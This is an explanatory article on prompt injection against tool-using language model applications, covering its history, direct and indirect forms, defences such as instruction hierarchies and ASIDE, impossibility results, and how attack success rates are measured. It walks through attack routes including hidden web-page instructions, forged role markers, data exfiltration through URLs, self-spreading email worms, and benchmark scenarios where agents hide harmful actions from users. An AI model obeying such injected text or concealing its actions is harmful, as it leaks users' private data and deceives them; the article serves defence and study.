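# Prompt injection as an unsolved security problem for tool-using language model applications

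## What is prompt injection, and why do tools make it dangerous?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the type of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and produces more text. Someone plants an instruction in text that the model should treat as data, or as less trusted input, and the model follows it. The result can be trivial, as when a translation program receives a sentence with an instruction to talk like a pirate and does so. It can also be a data breach, as when an email assistant reads a stranger's message and follows an instruction in it to forward its owner's private correspondence. Both programs have the same weakness, but the email assistant does more damage because its model can act on the instruction, using tools to search a mailbox and send mail.

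### How an application assembles the model's input

A person might ask an assistant each morning to summarise their new email. The assistant's language model cannot access the mailbox directly. Apart from what it learned in training, it has only what the application sends it, which is one long input made of several parts. The system prompt usually comes first. It is the developer's standing description of the assistant's job and how it should use its tools. The user's request and any earlier conversation come next, followed by the emails, which the application fetches and adds. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, describes the whole input as one stream of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

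Developers do label the parts. In the message format OpenAI publishes for its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. These labels help, but they don't fully separate the emails from the instructions because of how language models process text.

The application also turns the model's output into actions. A tool is an operation that the application offers to the model, such as searching mail or sending a message. The model only requests the operation, and other software runs it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a structured request that the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out before adding the result to the conversation. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model requests the tool "get_weather" with San Francisco as the location. The developer's code runs the function and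 returns the answer in a new user message, the same kind of message that carries the user's own words.

The harness is the software around the model that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. An agent is a language model that the harness runs in a loop, so it can call a tool, read the result and call another. A connector gives the agent access to an outside service or data store, such as a mailbox, a code host or a shared drive. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to discover and call outside tools and data sources.

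In the mailbox case, the owner asks for a summary and the model outputs a request for the newest messages. The harness checks that the assistant may read mail, fetches five emails, appends their text to the input and runs the model again. Suppose the fourth email contains a line telling the assistant to find private messages and forward them to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, it outputs another tool call instead of the summary. Unless the harness has some further check, it treats this call like any other, because the call names a legitimate tool, in the right format, on an account the owner connected on purpose. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password or exploit a bug in the mail server.

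### Where the name came from, and the two forms

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. He had asked it to translate a text from English to French, but the text included an instruction to ignore his request and print a taunt instead, and the model printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to his prompt that the text might contain instructions meant to trick the model, and that it must not follow them, but the model printed the taunt again.

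A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took it from SQL injection, an old attack on programs that build a database command by joining their own code directly to whatever a visitor types into a form. A visitor who types a fragment of code can change the command, and even delete a table. Programmers were building GPT-3 applications the same way, by joining a fixed instruction to a stranger's text. According to Rijo, the company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022 under the name "command injection".

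Goodside's experiments show direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the text into the application. Within days, Twitter users did the same to a recruitment startup's bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Willison recorded that they got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. This embarrassed the startup, but the bot could only post replies, and the attackers were its own users.

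Indirect prompt injection removes that last condition. The user is innocent, and the hostile text arrives in something the application fetches, such as a web page, a document or an email. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) tested this by building a chat application on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, fetching web addresses, reading and sending email, reading an address book and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content and touched no real systems. In one test, an incoming email caused the assistant to look up the owner's contacts and send them the same message. Other assistants might read it in turn, so the message could spread as a computer worm written in ordinary language. In another test, the assistant copied part of the payload (the injected text that carries the attacker's instruction) into its stored notes. After the researchers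 reset the session, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, when the stored text took effect again.

The researchers also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. They hid instructions in a part of the page that browsers do not display. One set of instructions told the model to learn the user's real name and to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but did not suggest how. In one session, a researcher posing as a journalist asked about the weather. The chatbot moved on to questions about work and pen names, and later urged the user to open a link. At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed text meant to get around its content rules, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page.

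Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations showed that the attack was possible in working software, but they gave no success rates. Some of the demonstrations worked poorly. For example, hidden instructions aimed at GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

Fetched text can hijack a model even when there is no attacker. In 2024 somebody built a demonstration chatbot that used the documentation for one of Willison's programs. When asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil, because the application had searched the documentation for relevant text and found a release note containing a sample prompt with instructions to pretend to be a gerbil. In his ongoing series *Prompt injection*, Willison classified this as an accidental case of indirect prompt injection.

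Large AI companies now often use "prompt injection" to mean only the indirect form. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the term means a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's results. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines it as an instruction that a third party, neither the user nor the AI, slips into the conversation. Goodside's translation trick would no longer count under either definition. The older, broader sense, which covers both forms, is still common in research, so two sources that use the term may be measuring different things.

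### How it differs from jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means trying to get a model to produce output that its makers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making napalm. People often call this prompt injection too. Willison objected in March 2024, arguing that an attack is prompt injection only if someone has combined trusted text with untrusted text. A user who coaxes those instructions out of a bare model is jailbreaking it, because no such text has been combined.

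The distinction matters because the two attacks usually have different victims and leave different evidence. A jailbreaker is a user who wants the forbidden text, whereas an indirect injection harms the user. The harmful act may also be something the assistant does every day, such as forwarding an email, which breaks no content rule. The instruction in the mailbox example is a problem only because of who wrote it. Willison therefore warns companies shopping for protection that a filter trained on known jailbreaks can catch the napalm request and still let the forwarding request through.

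Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injected instruction can override them, and an attacker can use jailbreaking techniques to get an injected instruction past a defence. Greshake and colleagues used the term "prompt injection" for attacks that get round content restrictions, so Willison's distinction doesn't hold in the older literature.

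### The same email at three levels of access

How much harm the stranger's email can do depends on the assistant that receives it.

In the simplest case, a chatbot has no tools, and the owner pastes the morning's emails into it and asks for a summary. If the model obeys the instruction to forward private messages, nothing leaves the mailbox, because the model cannot send anything and has only the emails the owner pasted, though it may claim to have forwarded them. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, judged that many applications of this type face little risk, because a person who supplies the text and is the only one to see the output has little to gain by tricking the program. Text from a third party is somewhat riskier. A differently worded email could make the model omit a message from the summary, misreport it, or add a false security notice with a link to a fraudulent site. The damage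 then depends on whether the owner believes what the model displays.

If the assistant can read the mailbox itself, an attacker only has to send a hostile email to get it into the model's input. Instructions in that email can also make the model search for other messages, such as password resets or contract drafts, and bring them into its input. The model still cannot forward them, and in the simplest design the private text only appears in a summary on the owner's screen, so the attacker learns nothing. Few products are that simple, though. Even with read-only access to the mail server, the model can leak private text if the application also loads images from the web, fetches pages or displays links. It can write the text into a web address, and a request for that address sends the text to the attacker's server. Willison describes this as one of many such routes in *The lethal trifecta for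 AI agents*.

An attacker needs no such detour when the model has permission to both read and send messages. The model searches for the private messages, then sends them to the attacker's address, using only permissions the owner granted. Willison described this case in April 2023, after developer Justin Alvey showed a prototype assistant that searched his email and sent replies on spoken command. Willison asked what it would do with an email telling it to forward the three most interesting recent messages to an outside address, delete them, and then delete the email containing the instructions. He did not report testing this on Alvey's prototype, but argued that nothing in an ordinary design would prevent it and that the deletions would leave the owner with little to notice. Permission to send messages also makes possible the worm that Greshake's team demonstrated.

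According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, an attacker needs what security engineers call a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In all three assistants, the email is the source, and the model could be identical and equally easy to fool. Only the sinks differ with the level of access, and the developer chooses them.

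The user's request can also affect the risk. OpenAI advises users against broad orders such as reviewing all their email and taking whatever action is needed, because hidden instructions mislead an agent more easily when it has that much latitude. Forwarding a message is plainly outside the task if the user asked for a summary, but it could pass for part of the job if the user told the agent to deal with everything.

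### Who the attacker is and what the attacker controls

In the mailbox case, the attacker can be anyone who knows the owner's address. They have no account on the assistant and cannot edit the system prompt, change the owner's request or choose which tools the agent has. Often they don't know which model will read the message, or when, and they may never see its reply. They control the wording of one piece of text and, within limits, where it appears.

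Greshake and colleagues distinguished between passive and active delivery of injected text. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves the text on a web page, in a social media post or in a code repository and waits for an application to retrieve it. In active delivery, the attacker sends it, for example by email. An attacker can also trick users into pasting the text themselves by slipping it into something they copy from a website. Attackers can easily hide the text in an image or encode it, or they can use a short first instruction to make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The researchers observed that prompt injection requires less technical skill, and less knowledge of the model, than other known attacks on machine learning systems.

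Prompt injection also scales. Anthropic warns that a single payload in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing particular users or systems. Many of those agents run on the same few models, so wording that works on one has a fair chance of working on others. It will not work on all of them, because system prompts, tools and permissions vary between applications, but failed attempts take the attacker almost no extra effort. An attacker can also use the same method against a single target, for example by emailing only one company's finance director.

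## Why can language models not reliably separate instructions from data?

The mail assistant's harness has a record of which words came from a stranger, because it fetched them. The model receives the system prompt, the owner's request and the stranger's email in one sequence, without that record. Whether it follows instructions in the email depends on how training has shaped its response to such sequences.

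### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes text, software looks up each token in a table to get its vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token in the model's calculations. In a standard model, the word "forward" gets the same vector whether the application's owner or a stranger wrote it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the model family, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages.

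The model passes these vectors through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from earlier positions. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats. A tool call is a sequence of these tokens, so the stranger's email feeds into the same calculation that determines whether the assistant sends mail.

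The harness labels each message's role with special tokens, which attackers can sometimes forge. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes ChatInject, an attack that puts imitation role markers into a tool's output so that the text appears to come from a more trusted source. Developers can strip such markers from fetched text, but the genuine markers are also just tokens in the sequence, and nothing in the model's computation stops the text after a tool marker from influencing the next action. Models give more weight to system and user messages because companies train them to, and because the conversations in their training data mostly show assistants following the system prompt.

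Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers affect the internal activity of four open-weight models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Since the wording never changed, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers. The researchers then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and marked them as tool output, which is how an injected command reaches an agent. On average, the probes still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role at most 20%. Text that sounded like a user's had much the same effect inside the model as text marked as a user's, and when the style and the marker conflicted, the style had the greater effect.

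This also affected what an agent did. In 1,000 further trials, a web page contained a command to send a secret file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied, and was sometimes just a sentence stating that what followed came from the user. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when the probe rated it most like user text. The largest model probed had 120 billion parameters, so the markers may have a stronger effect in the biggest commercial models.

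### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. Suppose a website looks up orders by surname. An unsafe version of the site puts whatever the visitor types between quotation marks in a database command. The database receives a single string and parses it into commands and values. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the value ends early, and the database can read the rest of the input as code.

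With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder for the surname. The database parses this as a search for rows in one table whose surname equals one value, before it receives the surname itself. The surname arrives separately and can only fill the placeholder. The database doesn't need to detect an attack, because it treats whatever the visitor types as a surname. If a visitor types a command to delete the table, the search returns no results because no customer has that surname.

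A language model has no step that fixes its task before it reads content such as an email. SQL's grammar determines which words are commands, but in English "please forward this to accounts" could be an order, a quotation or a sentence that somebody wants translated. A database can also compare surnames without interpreting them, whereas a model must process an email's meaning to summarise it, and it does so with the same calculation that selects its next action.

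In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that comparing the two is dangerous because many security professionals know SQL injection well and assume that prompt injection has a similar fix. In his example, a recruiter's program uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Inside the model, he wrote, there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give instructions priority over it, but both methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

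David C suggested treating the model as a confused deputy instead, an established term for a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. The mail assistant fits this description because it may send mail from the owner's account and the stranger may not. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C called language models "inherently confusable", meaning that developers can only reduce the risk, not remove it.

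### Why a ban on instructions in data would not work

A developer could train a model never to follow instructions in fetched text, and for some tasks this is the right behaviour. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that when a developer asks for a summary or translation, no instruction inside the text is legitimate. If a text to be translated contains an order, the model should translate the order instead of following it.

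Agents often have to follow instructions in the text they read. A programmer might ask one to install some software by following its README, the file that explains how to set up a project. A stranger wrote the commands in that file, but the agent has to run them to complete the task. Similarly, the owner of a mailbox might tell an assistant to "deal with the landlord's email", and the email asks for a copy of the signed lease. The assistant should probably send it. If the email also asks for three months of bank statements, whether to send them depends on what the owner would want and whether the landlord really wrote the email, and a fraudulent request can have exactly the same wording as an honest one.

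Wallace and colleagues warned that a model that never followed less trusted text would resist prompt injection but become much worse at following instructions in general. They therefore distinguished between aligned and misaligned instructions. An aligned instruction serves the goals and stays within the rules set by more trusted sources, and the model should follow it. For example, a user may tell a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish. A misaligned instruction conflicts with those goals or is unrelated to them.

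Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave some attacks possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions, for example by changing the details it puts into a tool call. If an attacker alters the account number on a supplier's invoice and the owner asks the assistant to pay it, the assistant can send the money to the attacker while following only the owner's instruction.

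### Attempts to build the separation into the model

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to teach a model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over those in tool results. For instructions aligned with higher-priority ones, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, this method raised robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack left out of training.

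The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. For web pages and other tool results, the researchers dropped their distinction between aligned and misaligned instructions and treated every instruction as misaligned, which would rule out the README task. They expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a successor from OpenAI, states the priority rule mathematically. The rule starts with the set of all possible responses and goes through the roles from most to least trusted. If *B* is the set of responses still allowed and *C* is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, the new allowed set is *B* ∩ *C*, the responses in both. If no response is in both, the model ignores that role's conflicting instructions and *B* stays the same.

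This works well for direct conflicts, such as a system prompt instruction to keep a PIN secret and a user request to reveal it. It works less well for the stranger's email. The owner asked for a summary and never prohibited forwarding, so the model can satisfy both requests by writing the summary and forwarding the messages. Read literally, the rule requires the model to forward them.

The training did help against injected instructions. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a program could grade, while another model kept searching for conflicting messages that would defeat it. The trained model resisted 100% of OpenAI's fixed set of attacks on agents, up from 44%. Paid testers who could revise their attacks still succeeded on 11.7% of the conflict tasks, down from 36.2% before the training. Another 2026 project, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies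 via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, extends the hierarchy to five levels and penalises violations near the top more heavily, but in both projects the priority is still a learned tendency.

In *StruQ* (2024), researchers divided the input into just two parts, a trusted prompt and untrusted data. Software in front of the model puts each part in its own marked section and removes any imitation markers from the data. The researchers then trained models to follow only the prompt section. This stopped a wide range of attacks written by people but only partly stopped computer-optimised attacks. One such method, GCG, uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string of tokens that makes the attacker's chosen output more likely.

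*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the marked sections and the filter but changes the training. The model learns from pairs of responses to prefer the one that follows the trusted instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), this brought the success of GCG attacks close to zero in the original tests. The same paper presents new attacks that use knowledge of the model's architecture to break this type of defence. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that the original success rates for StruQ and SecAlign came mainly from tests with one injected instruction, which told the model to print the word "Hacked!". Repeating the GCG tests with more varied tasks gave results significantly different from the published ones.

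*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's architecture so that a token gets a different vector when it is data than when it is an instruction. The software leaves an instruction token's vector unchanged and rotates a data token's vector by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The surrounding application decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't change a token's status by typing a marker. The researchers trained six small models on about 52,000 ordinary examples, with no attacks among them.

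With the rotation, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly at the model's first layer, whereas in ordinary models it could do so reliably only after several layers. Indirect injections succeeded on average 4.9% of the time on one test and 28.1% on another, compared with 14.7% and 45.6% for models that relied on markers and a written explanation. When the researchers gave injected text the vectors for instructions, a model obeyed it almost twice as often, so the rotation itself was helping.

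But the attacks that still succeed show that a model can have a clear internal signal that some text is data and still follow instructions in it. ASIDE also requires the application to know in advance which text is data, and the researchers tested it only on single exchanges, not on agents working through many steps. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists this kind of separation as an open research problem. According to the survey, the difficulty is making labels actually affect what the model does.

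### Is prevention impossible?

In the July 2026 post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case". A reader commented that the paper Schneier had linked was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might solve the problem. Researchers have proved several impossibility results in this area, but all are narrower than Schneier's statement.

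Pant and colleagues come closest to analyzing prompt injection itself. They consider models that decide on tool calls and process trusted and untrusted text through the same calculation, with no unforgeable label to separate the two. They first show that when both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate for identifying a text's source from the model's internal representation of it is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of trusted and untrusted representations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Some errors are therefore unavoidable if the distributions overlap at all. They also show that training alone cannot guarantee the same decision for every version of the same content, because an attacker can express it in endlessly many ways and training covers only a finite number.

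This supports the claim that training gives no guarantee. The paper's stronger conclusion, that the model must fail on some wording, doesn't follow, because a model may behave correctly on wordings that nobody tested. The overlap is certain for single tokens, but the researchers assume it for the model's later layers and support that assumption with measurements from one small model. Their definition of security requires only that equivalent wordings lead to the same decision, so a model that obeyed every injected instruction, however worded, would meet it. They exempt architectures with enforced separation, naming ASIDE as an early example, although ASIDE models still obeyed some injections.

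*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. It gives every prompt a danger score and calls a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. A developer might want a defence that rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, leaves safe prompts unchanged, and always produces a safe prompt. The paper proves that no defence can do all three if the possible prompts form one continuous space with both safe and unsafe regions. The researchers checked their proofs with the theorem-proving software Lean.

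The proof uses a series of safe prompts that get closer and closer to one whose score is exactly at the threshold. The defence leaves each safe prompt unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, so it must also leave the threshold prompt unchanged, even though that prompt's score is not below the threshold. That failure is marginal, and showing that clearly unsafe prompts also get through requires further assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover better training, new architectures, checks on the model's output or filters that simply block a prompt.

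A filter that inspects a model's outputs and blocks forbidden ones cannot enforce every rule without error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that if the model can produce any text at all, an error-free filter exists only when an algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases but not for some rules about what code will do when it runs, and any filter for such a rule makes infinitely many mistakes. Those mistakes could still be very rare in practice, since the proof sets no minimum average error rate. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that even where a perfect filter exists, it may take too long to run. A program that checks an agent's actions as they happen can enforce some rules exactly, such as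 a ban on a particular command.

None of these results proves that every useful language model must be open to prompt injection. That is an inference from how the models work and from four years in which attackers have kept finding ways past new defences. The inference is strong for models that process everything in one sequence and weaker for architectures that nobody has built yet, though those would also have to judge whether the landlord's request is genuine.

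### The comparison with scams

OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, "much like scams and social engineering on the web". The company wants users to trust the agent as they would a capable colleague who knows about security. The comparison with social engineering fits the landlord's email well, because an office clerk also has to decide whether a request is genuine and sometimes gets it wrong. Employers limit the damage with training, spending limits and second signatures.

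The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility to users. People can learn to recognise scams, according to the article, but prompt injection needs a technical fix that only OpenAI can provide. This criticism is only partly fair, because most of OpenAI's post describes the company's own work on training and safeguards, though it also asks users to check confirmation requests carefully.

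The comparison with human assistants has other weaknesses. In OpenAI's own demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Few human assistants would make that mistake. People also differ, so a trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next, whereas copies of a model share the same weaknesses. Unlike an employer with its staff, though, OpenAI can retrain its model and replace every copy at once, as it did for Atlas users that December.

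David C reached a similar practical conclusion without comparing models to people. He advised developers to reduce both the chance of a successful attack and the harm it can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he wrote, it may not be a good use for a language model.

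## How is attack success measured, and what do repeated attempts do to it?

Developers need to know how often attacks succeed to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the same test can give very different success rates depending on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded, but attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%).

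### Three ways to count success

A scenario is a test case made up of a user task, an environment and an attacker's goal. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and wants the assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The attempt-level success rate is the share of all attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The scenario-level success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The attempt-level rate is 1%, but the scenario-level rate could be anywhere from 10%, if all ten successes came from one scenario, to 100%, if each scenario produced one.

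Success within *k* attempts is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts on a scenario succeeds, averaged over scenarios. Researchers often write it as ASR@*k* (ASR is attack success rate). When a tester makes exactly *k* attempts at every scenario, the scenario-level rate estimates this probability, so that rate means little without the number of attempts. The competition's 13 of 37 doesn't correspond to any single *k*, because participants chose where to focus their effort. Some researchers report the complement. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses ARR@*k*, the share of scenarios that resisted all of the first *k* attempts.

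The attempt-level and scenario-level rates can move in opposite directions. In a 2026 coding test, Anthropic added probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions, to its model Claude Mythos 5. The attempt-level rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, or from about 36 to 33 successes in 8,000 attempts, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. That rise required only a few successes in new scenarios.

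### What else a success rate depends on

A static benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks. One of the best known is the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that also ran the competition above. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), it contains 4,700 attacks on 44 types of behaviour, selected from an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target and usually succeeds more often, so a low success rate on a static benchmark is weak evidence that a system can resist an attacker who adapts.

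Safeguards are protections outside the model, such as the probes, and some tests switch them off to measure the model alone. The agent-swarm researchers did this with Google's Gemini models. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios without the probes and in 4 with them. The figure of 13 applies to developers who use the model without the probes.

Testers also decide how much the attacker knows. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the whole conversation up to the point of attack and told them exactly which tool call to aim for. Real attackers seldom know this much, and the researchers described their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

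Attack success also depends on the type of application. Across all the models in the competition, 4.82% of attempts succeeded against agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 3.13% against agents operating a computer through its screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. This order doesn't hold for every model, since Claude Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable when operating a computer.

The definition of success can change the measured success rate by a factor of two or more. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model then found that the agent's reply to the user concealed it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the concealment check, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. The 16% may be the more relevant number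 for a company concerned about leaked files, since a leak does harm even if the agent's reply reveals it.

The success rate depends on which attacks are counted. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions. Of the submissions, 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions but only 3.2% of attempts. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered, since an agent that never opens the hostile page hasn't shown that it can resist the attack.

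Anthropic used another model to grade that browser test and warned that the grader might report some false successes. Such errors accumulate over many attempts. If a grader wrongly reports success once in 1,000 attempts, a scenario that no attack can break still has an 18% chance of counting as broken after 200 attempts. A program that checks whether the email actually left the mailbox avoids most of this problem.

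### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If attempts are independent and each has a *p* = 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99.3% in 500. For small *p*, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 0.69/*p* attempts, or 69 when *p* = 1%.

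In practice, scenarios differ. An assistant might almost never forward a password but often agree to mark an email as read. If scenario *i* has its own probability *p*ᵢ, success within *k* attempts is the average of

1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

over all the scenarios. For more than one attempt, this is lower than the result of putting the average *p* into the first formula, unless every scenario has the same probability.

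If attacks succeed with 10% probability per attempt in one scenario and never in another, the average success rate is 5% per attempt. If the rate were 5% in both scenarios, the chance of at least one success would be 40% within 10 attempts and 99.4% within 100. The actual averages are 33% and 50%, and further attempts cannot raise the average above 50% because attacks on the second scenario never succeed.

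This holds in general because 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ is a concave function of *p*, so its graph bends downwards. Its second derivative, −*k*(*k* − 1)(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻², is negative when *k* is greater than 1 and *p* is below 1. Raising *p* from 0 to 5% therefore adds more to the chance of eventual success than raising it from 5% to 10%. Jensen's inequality then implies that the average chance of eventual success across different values of *p* is at most the chance calculated from the average *p*.

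The same formula explains why success climbs quickly at first and slowly later. After *k* attempts, one more attempt adds the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ. Early attempts mostly break the easiest scenarios, and breaking those again doesn't raise the measure, so later gains come mostly from scenarios with small *p*ᵢ. As a rough guide, *k* attempts break most scenarios in which *p*ᵢ is well above 1/*k* and few in which it is well below. The easiest scenarios largely determine the attempt-level rate, so it is a poor predictor of how many attempts the hardest ones will withstand.

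### Claude Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with a chart of results from Gray Swan's benchmark. Willison (2025) lists the chart's values in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. With extended thinking on, attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63.0% within 100. The table compares these values with two calculations. One assumes that every attempt has a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario. The other assumes a 7.5% chance per attempt in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest.

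| Attempts per scenario | Measured | Constant 4.7% | Mixture of 7.5% and zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The constant rate is a fair approximation for 10 attempts but a very poor one for 100. The 63.0% success rate after 100 attempts would by itself fit a constant rate of about 1% per attempt, far below the measured 4.7%. The mixture fits all three values closely, which suggests that the attacks worked fairly often in most scenarios and hardly at all in the others.

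This doesn't show that 37% of the scenarios were safe. Many other mixtures would fit the same three numbers, and a success probability of one in 10,000 per attempt would look almost the same as zero after 100 attempts. The benchmark also used a fixed set of attacks, so a new attack might succeed in a scenario where all of those failed. Anthropic warned in the model's system card that determined attackers with time to work on particular weaknesses would probably do better.

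The chart's title refers to "prompt-injection style attacks", which leaves unclear what kinds of attack it measured. The system card gives results for two versions of the benchmark, one with only indirect prompt injection and one that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks. Success rates were higher in the combined version. The 63.0% figure shows how repeated attempts affect the success rate, but it isn't an estimate of the chance that a hostile email will hijack a mail assistant.

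### Power laws in repeated sampling

Researchers have studied the slow rise in success with repeated attempts in more detail for jailbreaks and for harmless tasks such as mathematics. In 2024, two groups found that success over many attempts followed a power law. The formula for a single problem predicts a much faster rise, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain the difference.

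In the data from both groups, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially on each mathematics problem and each of 159 harmful prompts, as (1 − *p*)ᵏ predicts. The power law appeared only in the average across problems. It provably arises when enough problems have extremely small success probabilities. The density of problems near *p* = 0 must behave like *p*ᵇ⁻¹, and the exponent of the power law is then *b*. Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attackers jailbroke it on every prompt within their budget, so it had no group of very hard prompts to slow the average down, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

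If half the scenarios survive 100 attempts, 0.1% would survive 1,000 under a constant *p*, compared with 28% under a power law in which the surviving share shrinks as *k*^−0.25.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assumed that success probabilities across harmful requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large *N*, the share of requests that survive *N* attempts is then approximately

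Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × *N*^−α,

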